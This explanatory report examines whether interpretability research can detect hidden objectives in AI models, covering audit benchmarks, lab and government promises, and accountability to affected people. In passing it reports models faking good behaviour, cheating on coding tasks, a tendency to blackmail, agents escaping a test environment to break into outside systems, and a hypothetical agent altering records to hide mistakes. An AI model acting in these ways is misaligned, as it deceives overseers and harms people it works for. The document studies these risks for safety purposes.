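Neel Nanda, who leads the company's interpretability work on language models, explained in 2025 why he had stopped believing that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He had been persuaded by the argument that a sophisticated model can fake good behaviour, but that faking its internal processing should be much harder. In his view, this argument accounts for the flaws of behavioural testing but not for equally basic flaws in the study of internals. Networks pack many concepts into the same neurons,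 and the tools for separating them make errors, so an investigator cannot be confident that nothing has been missed.

Nanda does not think black-box methods are highly reliable either. He recommends combining imperfect methods, including ones that read internals, which make different errors from the others. A developer can check progress towards this pragmatic aim by testing whether a method improves detection on a particular task. He is less sure about the distant future, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find something that people have not.

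In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott reject the mechanistic approach more thoroughly. They compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a model with terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. Any such explanation would leave out unusual cases, where they expect much of the danger to be.

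Hendrycks and Hiscott also describe the returns on more than a decade of research into model internals as roughly nonexistent. They point to work at DeepMind, where researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the question changed slightly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression gives good reason to doubt that a whole model can be certified. It is less convincing as an objection to searching for one particular thing, because the researchers who removed Sonnet 4.5's suspicion did not need a complete account of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which reads and alters broad patterns of activation without tracing the mechanisms that produce them. This approach has also had mixed results. The honesty tool that did badly in AuditBench works in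 much this way, but a similar tool based on prompts that draw out confessions was among the better white-box methods.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies to the sceptics that biologists have not given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks ought to be easier to understand because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He adds that studying internals has already improved models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern from earlier in a text, led to better designs for another type of network.

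On safety, Potts largely concedes the point, writing that he still had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and corrected it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, analysing the model's internals did not help anyone foresee or fix the problem. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

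The blackmail experiment, published eleven months later, may be the success story Potts wanted. It revealed a risk that a standard test had missed, in a model Anthropic had already released.

Surveys of the field have remained cautious. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (January 2025) that the field had "considerable distance to cover" before meeting most of its goals. Almost two years later, Barez and colleagues asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They consider it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable and sufficient for the serious failures that behavioural methods handle poorly, such as deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. They treat mechanistic work as one method among many and list false confidence from partial understanding as one of its risks.

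### When a search finds nothing

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much a clean audit should reassure a developer who starts with the same 10 per cent suspicion. Suppose the audit never flags a model that has no hidden objective. If it detects 58 per cent of hidden objectives, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, finding nothing lowers the suspicion to 4.5 per cent. If it detects 22.2 per cent, the average across tools for the hardest group of models, finding nothing lowers the suspicion only to 8 per cent. Both detection rates are generous because they count one correct guess in ten as a detection.

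Each method also has known blind spots. The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. The patterns it picks out account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, so a hidden objective could affect the rest without appearing in its readings.

An investigator may also look at the wrong moment. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's answers. They did not appear on other kinds of request, a possibility Chalmers had raised.

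If several methods with different weaknesses all found no hidden objective, that would justify more confidence than the same result from any one of them. How much more depends on how often the methods miss hidden objectives, which researchers have measured only on deliberately planted ones.

### From planted objectives to natural ones

Planted objectives may be unusually easy to find. Researchers usually add them through brief extra training on a narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues found that such training leaves readable traces in a small part of a model's activations. An objective that developed gradually over a model's whole training might be spread more widely. AuditBench indirectly supports this concern, since the tools' success varied greatly with the method of planting.

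Planted objectives could also be harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models to resist questioning. A model that picked up a bad habit by accident might reveal it to anyone who asked. Sheshadri and colleagues don't claim to know which kind of training best resembles the problems future models will have, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

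The cheating model is closer to a natural case, because nobody directly trained its wider misbehaviour. But its training began with invented documents describing ways to cheat, and the suspicious words already appeared in the lens after that stage, before the model had practised any cheating. The lens may therefore have been detecting, at least in part, the content of those documents. The bank's model would have come to favour loan officers' wishes without any such documents, because training rewarded it for files the officers liked. None of these studies measured how often investigators find an objective that arose that way.

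## What have laboratories and governments promised about interpretability since 2023?

Laboratories and governments were making plans for interpretability well before Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often it helps to find a hidden objective. Some documents describe it as a field worth funding. Others rely on it for evidence that a model is safe to release, or cite it as a reason to hold off on regulation. Results that justify more research may be far too weak to justify releasing a model, so a promise about interpretability is hard to assess without knowing its purpose.

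### NIST's definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, issued its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The framework is voluntary and lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output in the context of what its designers built it to do.

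NIST's definitions almost reverse how the two research traditions use these terms. Under them, tracing a circuit in the bank's model would contribute to explainability, while telling the refused applicant why the model marked her down would contribute to interpretability. A company that promised "interpretability" in this sense could keep its promise by explaining its decisions better in refusal letters.

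NIST says both ideas assume that people perceive a risk because they can't make sense of a system's output. That may be true of an applicant who distrusts a correct decision, but it doesn't fit a system with a hidden objective, where the output may make perfect sense and the risk is real. The chapter recommends describing how a system works in terms suited to the reader's role and skill. It also says explainable systems are easier to debug, monitor and audit, which is closer to what safety researchers want. NIST is now revising the framework.

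### Anthropic's request and OpenAI's deadline

In June 2023, Anthropic responded to a request for comments on AI accountability from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. Its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* called mechanistic interpretability the most comprehensive way to make models transparent. The company said it could eventually help developers catch problems such as deception and unknown capabilities before release. It compared interpretability to biology's role in medicine, where understanding the biology improves safety alongside the tests that regulators require.

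Anthropic asked for government grants to universities, nonprofits and companies, partly so that people outside the leading laboratories could work on smaller models. But it opposed any immediate requirement that models be interpretable. It wrote that developers could not comply and that nobody knew when they would be able to. Nobody knew how to measure interpretability either, so a regulator could not have checked compliance. Anthropic also warned governments against "explanations" that gave no real and measurable insight into a model.

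Anthropic supported other regulation in the same document. It wanted the government to require outside adversarial testing before models were released, and to make companies disclose how they evaluated their models, confidentially if necessary. It also accepted that the government might one day reasonably set explainability requirements for models above some level of capability, which would give laboratories a reason to invest in the research.

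A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to get AI systems much smarter than people to follow human intentions. The company said it would dedicate to the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up that system's work.

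Under this plan, the team would check whether the automated researcher was aligned by automating the search for bad behaviour and, using interpretability, for "problematic internals". It would also deliberately train misaligned models and test whether its methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment, much as Marks and colleagues later did at Anthropic. OpenAI admitted that it might fail, and said that a solution would have to include enough evidence to convince other researchers, which is a higher standard than most later promises set.

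The team lasted less than a year. Fortune (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had disbanded it amid resignations. About half a dozen unnamed sources said that the company had never provided the promised computing power and that its leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had spread the pledge over four years, so it could in principle have provided the computing power later, but it had already disbanded the team. The pledge also covered alignment research as a whole, so OpenAI could have kept it while spending very little of the computing power on interpretability.

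### The claim that the problem was solved

On 6 December 2023, Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, submitted a statement to a US Senate forum on AI risk. He wrote that advocates of safety rules often pointed to the "blackbox" nature of AI models, but that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem". *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) does not identify the advances.

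The claim was part of an argument for open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone may download. Casado argued that open-source software is safer because thousands or even millions of people can check each line for flaws, and that this scrutiny makes overbearing regulation unnecessary. The comparison fails for neural networks because people can't read weights the way they read code, even when the weights are public.

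Andreessen Horowitz had already made much the same claim to President Biden, in a letter objecting to the executive order on AI he issued in the autumn of 2023. The letter's signatories included the heads of Replit, Mistral and Shopify, according to the Press Herald. The firm also told a committee of Britain's House of Lords, in written evidence, that recent advances had "resolved" the issue.

Interpretability researchers rejected the statement. Sharkey and colleagues called it false in their survey of the field's open problems, and cited it as an example of people using modest progress to lobby against regulation. Neel Nanda said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns of disaster from advanced AI.

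According to If Anyone Builds It, Casado later acknowledged when pressed that the statement wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he hadn't proofread it and that the claim was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. The website reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government. The website is written by committed opponents of the firm's position, but the original claim is on record in Casado's own words.

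Outsiders had reason to doubt the claim at the time. Six months before the Senate forum, Anthropic had told the US government that the challenge "remains unsolved", even though it had good reason to advertise its progress.

A demonstration in December 2024 gives a better idea of the state of the field. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce asked a small version of Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it chose 9.11. Some of the strongest activations were in places associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model gave the right answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the website, applauded because he had never seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He also noted that such a mistake would have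 been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

### Amodei's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He argued that nobody can stop AI from advancing, but that people can influence the order in which things happen. He wanted researchers to understand AI systems before they became overwhelmingly powerful, and worried that researchers were not on track to do so. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported that he was "very concerned" about deploying more powerful systems without better understanding how they worked. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

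It is hard to say what would count as meeting the goal, because "most" might mean 60 per cent or 95 per cent. A detection rate of 60 per cent would be little better than the best tool in AuditBench achieved. If the methods detected 95 per cent of problems and raised no false alarms, finding nothing would lower an estimated 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective to about 0.6 per cent. Anthropic would also have to know how many problems its methods had missed, and so far researchers have measured that only for problems they planted.

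Anthropic did not promise to delay any model if it missed the goal, so it remained free to release new models in the meantime. Amodei's concern about deploying systems that nobody understands was therefore a reason to work faster on interpretability. The same month, Shah and colleagues expressed doubts about using interpretability for release decisions. Nanda argued against relying on interpretability for safeguards, partly in reply to Amodei.

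Amodei's position on regulation had changed only a little from Anthropic's in 2023. ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI* reports that he wanted governments to adopt limited rules that would encourage interpretability research. He still thought it too early to require companies to examine their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what a law should make them do. But he favoured making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

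Amodei also gave a commercial reason for the research, writing that opacity keeps AI out of some financial work, such as mortgage assessments, because the law requires those decisions to be explainable. But the bank may be able to explain a refusal without understanding its model's internals, by running altered applications through the model to see how its decision changes. Mechanistic research could still help the bank check which factors the model actually used.

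### The Singapore Consensus

Two days after Amodei published his essay, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government AI safety institutes, all taking part as individuals. *The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) sets out the result. It builds on the first International AI Safety Report, which 33 governments backed, and does not cover policy research.

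The document puts interpretability under verification, meaning the work of checking that a system does what its specification requires. It then treats mechanistic interpretability and explainability as separate entries:

| | Mechanistic interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Shows how a model works and represents concepts internally | Attributes a model's behaviour to features of its inputs |
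| What it is for | Finding properties such as deception, and supporting a case that a system is safe | Diagnosing errors and determining accountability for failures |
| Main weakness | Needs methods that scale and do better than black-box ones | Current tools are often unreliable |

This is one of the clearest official acknowledgements that the two kinds of research serve different purposes. It also shows that the terms are not settled. "Explainability" here means roughly the explanation the refused applicant would want, whereas NIST uses it to mean an account of the mechanism. A reader who compared the two documents without checking their definitions could easily conclude that they agreed.

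Tegmark and colleagues write that mechanistic work could, if thorough enough, support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. In another entry they say that researchers cannot inspect a system's goals directly, and that its behaviour fits coherent principles only some of the time. They also note that researchers often can't tell what, if anything, a model takes to be true, so they have no working definition of honesty for it.

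The document's idea of accountability is narrower than the applicant's. It concerns finding out what caused a failure, which a court or an engineer might need to know, and the entry does not mention letting an affected person challenge a decision. The document is still a useful standard for judging later work. Mechanistic methods were supposed to beat black-box ones, but in AuditBench, published the next year, the three most successful tools were all black-box.

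### Government plans in 2025

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made interpretability a federal research priority. It acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a language model produced a particular output, and that the resulting unpredictability makes the technology hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended that DARPA, which ran the explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021, lead a programme on interpreting AI systems, controlling them and making them robust to attack.

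DARPA's earlier programme had judged explanations by their effect on users. The new plan focused more on whether the government could predict what a system would do. It called for agencies to fund research but did not require companies to interpret their models before selling them, even to the government. The plan was otherwise strongly deregulatory, so its support for interpretability doesn't imply support for a legal duty to use it.

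The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models appeared in the same month. Its safety chapter commits the developers that sign it to thorough evaluations of models with systemic risk. Its examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task, but not reading a model's internals. A developer may still read internals, but could in practice evaluate only behaviour. The code is voluntary, though developers can use it to show that they are meeting their binding duties under the AI Act.

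### From promises to practice in 2026

By 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability in its safety reports more than its formal promises required, for instance to study whether its models recognised when they were being tested. But reporting findings is different from specifying in advance which ones would stop a release.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which gave developers a new reason to want methods that read model internals. These methods become more valuable if models reveal less in their reasoning, but the greater need for them doesn't make them more accurate.

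California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so it can turn a voluntary promise into a duty. If the developer of the bank's model committed in its framework to searching the model's internals for signs of deception before each release, the state attorney general could act when it skipped a search. The developer could avoid this risk by leaving interpretability out of the framework or describing it only as something it hopes to use.

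The main commitments and claims stood as follows at the end of 2026:

| Who and when | What they promised, asked for or claimed | By when | Does it bind anyone? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, January 2023 | Guidance that AI should be explainable and interpretable | No date | No | Under revision |
| Anthropic, June 2023 | Public money for research, and no requirement yet for interpretable models | No date | No, it was a request | The EU code and the Action Plan contain no such requirement |
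| OpenAI, July 2023 | A solution to superalignment, with 20 per cent of the computing power secured by then | July 2027 | No | Team disbanded in 2024; computing power never provided, according to Fortune's sources |
| Casado, December 2023 | The black-box problem was already solved | Already done | No, it was a claim | False, as Casado later conceded |
| Amodei, April 2025 | Interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | 2027 | No | Not yet due, and hard to measure |
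| Tegmark and colleagues, 2025 | Mechanistic methods that beat black-box ones, and more reliable explanations | No date | No | Black-box tools still did best in AuditBench |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | A federal research programme | No date | It directs agencies, not developers | It set no technical target to judge the programme by |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Thorough evaluation, without naming interpretability among the example methods | Ongoing | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties | The Commission has been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August 2026 |

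### What the promises can support

The case for funding the research is the easiest to defend. Methods that read model internals revealed a tendency to blackmail that Anthropic's behavioural test had missed, so they can find things worth knowing, and their failures are a reason to look for better methods. Hendrycks and Hiscott would object that a decade of such work has produced almost nothing, and that the money should go to other approaches. The policy documents don't address this objection, because they seldom compare interpretability with the alternatives or say how much funding it should receive. If Anyone Builds It puts the field in early 2025 at about 0.1 per cent as many people as work on making AI more capable, and 0.01 per cent as much funding. These are guesses by people who want the field to grow, but even if they are ten times too low, the field was tiny given the importance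 that officials and executives attached to it.

The case for using interpretability as evidence for release is much weaker. It can strengthen a safety case when it agrees with other tests, and a worrying result is a good reason to delay. None of the documents in the table makes a release depend on what a model's internals show. A commitment that did so would have to specify which methods the developer will use, how often they miss known problems, and what happens after a bad result. Without these details, a developer can explain away a worrying result while still citing reassuring ones.

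Casado told lawmakers that they did not need safety rules because researchers could now explain how AI models work internally. That claim was false, so the argument fails. Anthropic told officials not to require interpretable models because researchers could not yet explain how models work. That argument was sound in 2023 and still holds for any rule that would require a developer to explain a whole large model, since nobody can do that.

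However, it justifies postponing only that kind of rule. Regulators could give outside investigators white-box access, or make developers report which interpretability methods they tried and what they found, even while the methods are unreliable. Amodei himself favours such disclosure. Anthropic's argument also depends on the state of the research, so it should stop applying at some point. Neither the company in 2023 nor Amodei in 2025 named a result that would show it no longer applied.

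## Does research on model internals leave out the people affected by AI?

Laboratories made most of their promises about interpretability to governments and other researchers. Someone like the refused applicant could fairly ask what this research would do for her.

The strongest version of the criticism is that mechanistic interpretability leaves the main questions of accountability unaddressed. On this view, a model does harm together with the institution that uses it, so nobody can find all the causes by studying the model alone. The people harmed need reasons, remedies and a say in how the institution uses the model, but researchers in mechanistic interpretability study only the model, and only specialists can understand their findings.

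No single critic seems to have made this whole case against mechanistic interpretability specifically. Different people have made parts of it, and some of them were writing about other research.

### The model and the institution that uses it

The claim about institutions comes mainly from Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. They were criticising computer scientists in their own field who tried to build fairness into algorithms. They argued that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as criminal justice or employment, and not of the technical tools inside it.

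"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" names five "traps" for researchers working on fair machine learning. In the framing trap, a researcher proves something about a model but overlooks the people who act on its output. For instance, some courts give judges a score for the risk that a defendant will not return for trial, and the developer may guarantee that the score treats racial groups almost equally. If judges follow the score for some defendants and ignore it for others, the guarantee no longer applies to their decisions about whom to release.

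The same could happen at the bank if its loan officers overruled the model more often. Suppose the model recommends refusing 20 per cent of applicants from each of two neighbourhoods, and officers overturn half of those recommendations in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. The bank then refuses 10 per cent of applicants from the first and 18 per cent from the second. An investigator with a complete account of the model's internals could explain why it recommended refusing 20 per cent in each neighbourhood, but not why the bank's final refusal rates differ.

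The 2021 paper *AI Development for the Public Interest* extended the five traps to other technical subfields of AI. Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, come closest to applying the argument to mechanistic interpretability. They class it as "model-centric", along with LIME and SHAP, and argue that some outputs also need a "socio-structural" explanation, which describes the social conditions behind the data and the model's use.

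Smart and Kasirzadeh's main example is an algorithm that US hospitals used to decide which patients should get extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues found that it gave Black patients lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. Its designers used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But care for Black patients cost on average $1,800 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because Black patients had less access to care. According to Smart and Kasirzadeh, a model-centric explanation would show that cost mattered but not why cost was a biased measure.

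The example is a good one because there was no hidden mechanism to discover. But anyone who wanted to correct the algorithm still had to know that it was predicting costs, so the example doesn't show that studying the model is useless. Smart and Kasirzadeh conclude only that model-centric explanations can be inadequate, a milder claim than the one at the start of this section's argument.

Their point also applies to the bank model's imagined hidden objective, which the model learned from a reward tied to loan officers' approval. An investigator might find that objective in the activations, and the developer might remove it. But if the reward stayed the same, the next version could learn it again, along with any prejudices the officers had.

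### Reasons, remedies and a say

Huang and Grote have argued that affected people need reasons. On remedies, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes how responsibility for an automated decision is spread over "many hands", including dataset creators, developers, vendors and operators. It calls for lasting institutions that identify who is accountable and make them answer. It also warns that developers can escape blame by pointing to inherent properties of the model. A finding about internals could help them do this. The bank might truthfully tell the applicant that a faulty component caused her refusal, but she still would not know whether the developer, the bank or the loan officer owed her anything.

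Selbst and colleagues also call for affected people to have a say, arguing that ideas of fairness are politically disputed and change over time. Anyone who fixes one definition in code takes a side in that dispute. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) draw attention to "indirect stakeholders", people affected by a model they don't use. Their example is a patient whose doctor takes notes with a language model, and the loan applicant is in the same position. They want developers to identify the most affected people early and involve them throughout the design.

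Interpretability researchers supply much of the evidence that outsiders find their work hard to use. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) write that people outside the field rarely adopt its techniques, because using them requires specialised software and a deep understanding of model internals. Sharkey and colleagues concede that researchers often study models "in a vacuum". They note that it may be hard to find how a model represents fairness, for example, because what counts as fair depends on the context. They also report the philosopher Maya Krishnan's objection that people who want fair or safe systems may not need interpretability at all, and that researchers have mistaken one possible solution for the problem.

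Even so, Sharkey and colleagues hope that mechanistic work will help auditors find rare but serious errors and help citizens get the explanations that the GDPR promises them. *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025) argues that machine learning researchers should have to defend social claims like these, because the gap between the claims and reality largely escapes scrutiny. The claim about the GDPR needs some defence because a bank can already explain many refusals without studying its model's internals, by running altered applications through the model.

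### Explainable AI faced the same charge

Researchers who work on explaining decisions also face the criticism that they neglect the people those decisions affect. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote that organisations generally put engineers' priorities ahead of the needs of users and affected communities.

Newman compared three groups' goals. A survey from an engineering institute emphasised controlling and improving systems. An overview of DARPA's programme emphasised helping users predict a system's behaviour and work with it. Only a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, listed people's agency in decisions as a goal.

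Her evidence of what organisations actually did came mainly from two interview studies, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) and *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020).

| Study | Whom the researchers interviewed | Length of interview | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, first group | About 20 data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not use explanation tools | One hour | What they would want from such tools |
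| Bhatt and colleagues, second group | About 30 people from about 20 companies, universities and non-profit organisations | Half an hour to two hours | How organisations used explanations, and for whom |
| Liao and colleagues | 20 designers and user-experience specialists working on AI products at IBM | 45 to 60 minutes | What users wanted to know, and what stood in the way |

Bhatt and colleagues found that most explanations went to machine learning engineers, who used them to debug models. Of the eight example uses they listed, five were for engineers and the other three were for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None was for the person the model had assessed. Their term "end user" included anyone who made a decision based on a model's output, so an explanation for a loan officer could count as one for an end user.

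Organisations said they kept explanations internal because the explanations often clashed with experts' understanding, realistic counterfactuals were hard to compute, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many also had no clear idea what they wanted an explanation to achieve.

At IBM, 37.5 per cent of the products explained individual decisions. The designers often wanted to explain more but had to protect proprietary data and avoid legal or marketing problems. What users wanted to know depended on what they planned to do next. One designer of a supply-chain tool said that managers needed the reason for a predicted delay because a quick phone call might fix a small problem but not a delay caused by weather. Liao and colleagues collected 170 questions that users might ask. Of these, 46 were not covered by the list they had drawn up from existing explanation methods, though nearly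 half of the 46 were too specific to one product to be of general interest.

These studies are good evidence about who received explanations, but both were small and neither used a random sample. People who had been refused a loan or a job were also not asked what they would have done with an explanation. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, still cites Bhatt and colleagues for the claim that engineers mainly use explanations for debugging. The citation shows the finding's influence but doesn't independently confirm it.

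Newman also doubted that better explanations would be enough. When students in England learned that an algorithm had set their grades partly according to their schools' past results, they understood the problem and protested. She called for independent audits and updated liability rules as well as explanations.

Explanation methods reached engineers first, even though some of the methods' inventors had people like the loan applicant in mind. Mechanistic methods are harder to use and mostly intended for researchers and developers, so there is even less reason to expect them to reach her without help.

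### Judging interpretability by what people can do with it

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the actions it makes possible outside the field, which could address part of this criticism. A finding is "actionable" if it leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, such as changing a model's training or overriding its output.

They measure this by concreteness, which is how precisely researchers describe the action, and validation, which is how well researchers have shown that it works. Suppose researchers find a component through which the length of an applicant's letter affects the bank model's recommendation. If they write that this "could inform work on fairness", the finding scores low on both. If they specify how to suppress the component, the finding becomes concrete. To validate it, they would have to show that suppressing the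 component removes the effect of long letters without making the model worse at judging credit, and preferably that this works better than telling the model to ignore length.

At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who flagged them as insufficiently actionable. This figure is hard to generalise to the whole field. One critical reviewer was enough for a paper to count, which may make the figure too high. But researchers who submitted to this workshop had more reason than most to think about practical uses, so papers elsewhere might do worse.

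The proposal also asks researchers to say who could act on their findings. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences: developers and researchers, engineers who deploy models, domain experts, end users, and policymakers and auditors. The loan applicant fits none of them, because she neither uses nor oversees the model. They mention a loan applicant only when summarizing earlier research on recourse, in the example of a person who raises their income to get a loan.

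Adding a sixth audience would be easy, but the standard would still favour people who already have the power to act. A developer can do a great deal with a finding about one component, while the applicant can do almost nothing with it unless the bank has to reconsider her case. A finding that helped the bank defend a bad decision could also count as actionable. The standard helps show whether research has any practical effect, but it does not specify whose purposes that effect should serve.

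Some researchers reject the standard or want a narrower one. David Bau defends curiosity-driven research, arguing that nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. Others think safety is the only practical goal that matters. Orgad and colleagues reply that they don't expect every project to be immediately useful, and that interpretability should serve people's other needs as well as safety.

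### People who never asked for a decision

Safety researchers can reply that a deceptive model endangers people who never asked it for a decision. If an AI agent at the bank altered records to hide its mistakes, depositors who had never applied for a loan could lose money. They would have no refusal to contest and might not know that the bank used AI, so a right to an explanation would help them little. A method that detected the deception could protect them.

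Ziems and colleagues accept part of this argument, although they approach AI from the perspective of its users and the public. They write that researchers can't understand why a model deceives people just by examining its outputs afterwards, and they recommend interpretability for this purpose. They see a different purpose for explainability, which is to give people reasons for individual outputs so that they can contest those outputs.

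Mechanistic methods may also help people affected by AI decisions. Orgad and colleagues cite research suggesting that activation patching can show when a model relies too heavily on patients' demographic details in making clinical predictions. A patient who suspected discrimination could use such evidence if a hospital or regulator gave it to her.

This reply refutes the claim that research on internals has nothing to offer the people affected by AI. How much the research offers depends on whether its methods work, and they still miss many hidden objectives that researchers have planted in models. The reply also doesn't meet the demand that affected people have a say in the research, because people can benefit from a safety test without having any influence over it.

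### The comparison with drug trials

A defender of mechanistic research might add that a safety test can protect people who can't interpret its results. Few patients could check the statistics of a drug trial, but they are safer because someone did. We also don't expect the statisticians to compensate injured patients, since that is the job of other institutions. The comparison is a fair answer to the complaint that only specialists can read mechanistic findings.

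But patients have reason to rely on drug trials partly because of conditions outside the trials. A public regulator decides whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, and the manufacturer generally can't sell it without approval. The patient who bears the risk usually also hopes to benefit, and she can normally refuse the drug. If the drug harms people, the regulator can withdraw it.

For AI models, developers make more of these decisions themselves. In the earlier example, a search that found nothing reduced the chance of a hidden objective from 10 per cent to just under 4 per cent. Studying the model's internals can't determine whether 4 per cent is acceptable. A company that expects to profit from the release might accept that risk, while someone who would share only in the harm might not. California's SB 53 requires large developers to write and follow their own frameworks. The European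 Commission can fine developers under the AI Act, but they don't need its approval before releasing a model.

Someone also has to decide what the test should detect. Ziems and colleagues report that ideas of safety vary with ethnicity, age and gender, and that a model's behaviour depends on whose ideas its developers use in training. If the harsh loan summaries in the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues were an automatic response and not a strategy, a detector of strategic deception would be correct not to flag them. The applicants could still fairly say that it was built to detect the wrong thing.

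Objecting is also harder for the applicant. She may be able to contest the bank's refusal, but she has no comparable procedure for challenging a developer's judgment that the remaining risk of a hidden objective is small enough. She can't decline the model as she could decline a drug, because the bank chose it. She could apply elsewhere, but another bank might use the same model.

People could have a say in these decisions without technical training. A panel that included loan applicants could help decide which kinds of hidden bias to test for and how much risk to accept, and specialists could then run the tests. Its members would disagree, and Ziems and colleagues warn that democratic methods can drown out minority groups, although they think political philosophy offers ways to reduce this danger. The panel would also need some power over the outcome, since developers have commercial reasons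 to go ahead with a release. For example, a regulator could have the power to delay the release on the panel's advice.

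## Does interpretability research serve the interests of AI laboratories?

Even if a panel of loan applicants helped decide what a safety test should look for, the people who ran the test might still work for the company that built the model. AI laboratories do much of the research on model internals, and they benefit commercially if the public believes that someone understands their products. Critics draw four conclusions from this, and often run them together:

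- Laboratories decide which questions researchers study.
- Only laboratories can inspect the internals of their strongest models.
- Laboratories' publications present them as the people best able to diagnose the danger.
- Laboratories use the research to resist outside control.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a company might let outsiders inspect everything and still use its research to promote itself.

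### Who chooses the questions

Moller argues in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)* that commercial bias enters interpretability research early, when funders decide which questions are worth asking and which methods count, and that it seldom involves fabrication. She points to other industries where this has happened, and to the concentration of computing power and talent in a few AI firms. This makes the claim plausible, but she doesn't show what researchers would have studied under different funding.

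Saphra and Wiegreffe found that money and attention drew established researchers to the "mechanistic" label. This is only weak evidence that funding changed what people study, because a researcher can rename a project without changing the work.

The clearest example of a company limiting investigators' questions is an incident investigation at OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation. Three researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

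The questions a laboratory chooses to study may still serve the public. A company that fears its model is deceptive will study deception, which outsiders also want. Laboratories are more likely to neglect questions that matter mainly to outsiders, such as whether a bank's model gives people lower scores for writing long letters.

### Who can look inside

People who negotiate over audits usually distinguish three levels of access to a model:

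| Access | What the investigator can see or change | What she could do with the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run altered applications and compare the recommendations |
| Grey-box | Some intermediate information too, such as the probability of each possible next word | See how close the model came to recommending the opposite |
| White-box | Weights and activations, often with permission to alter them | Train a probe, suppress a pattern of activations or retrain the model |

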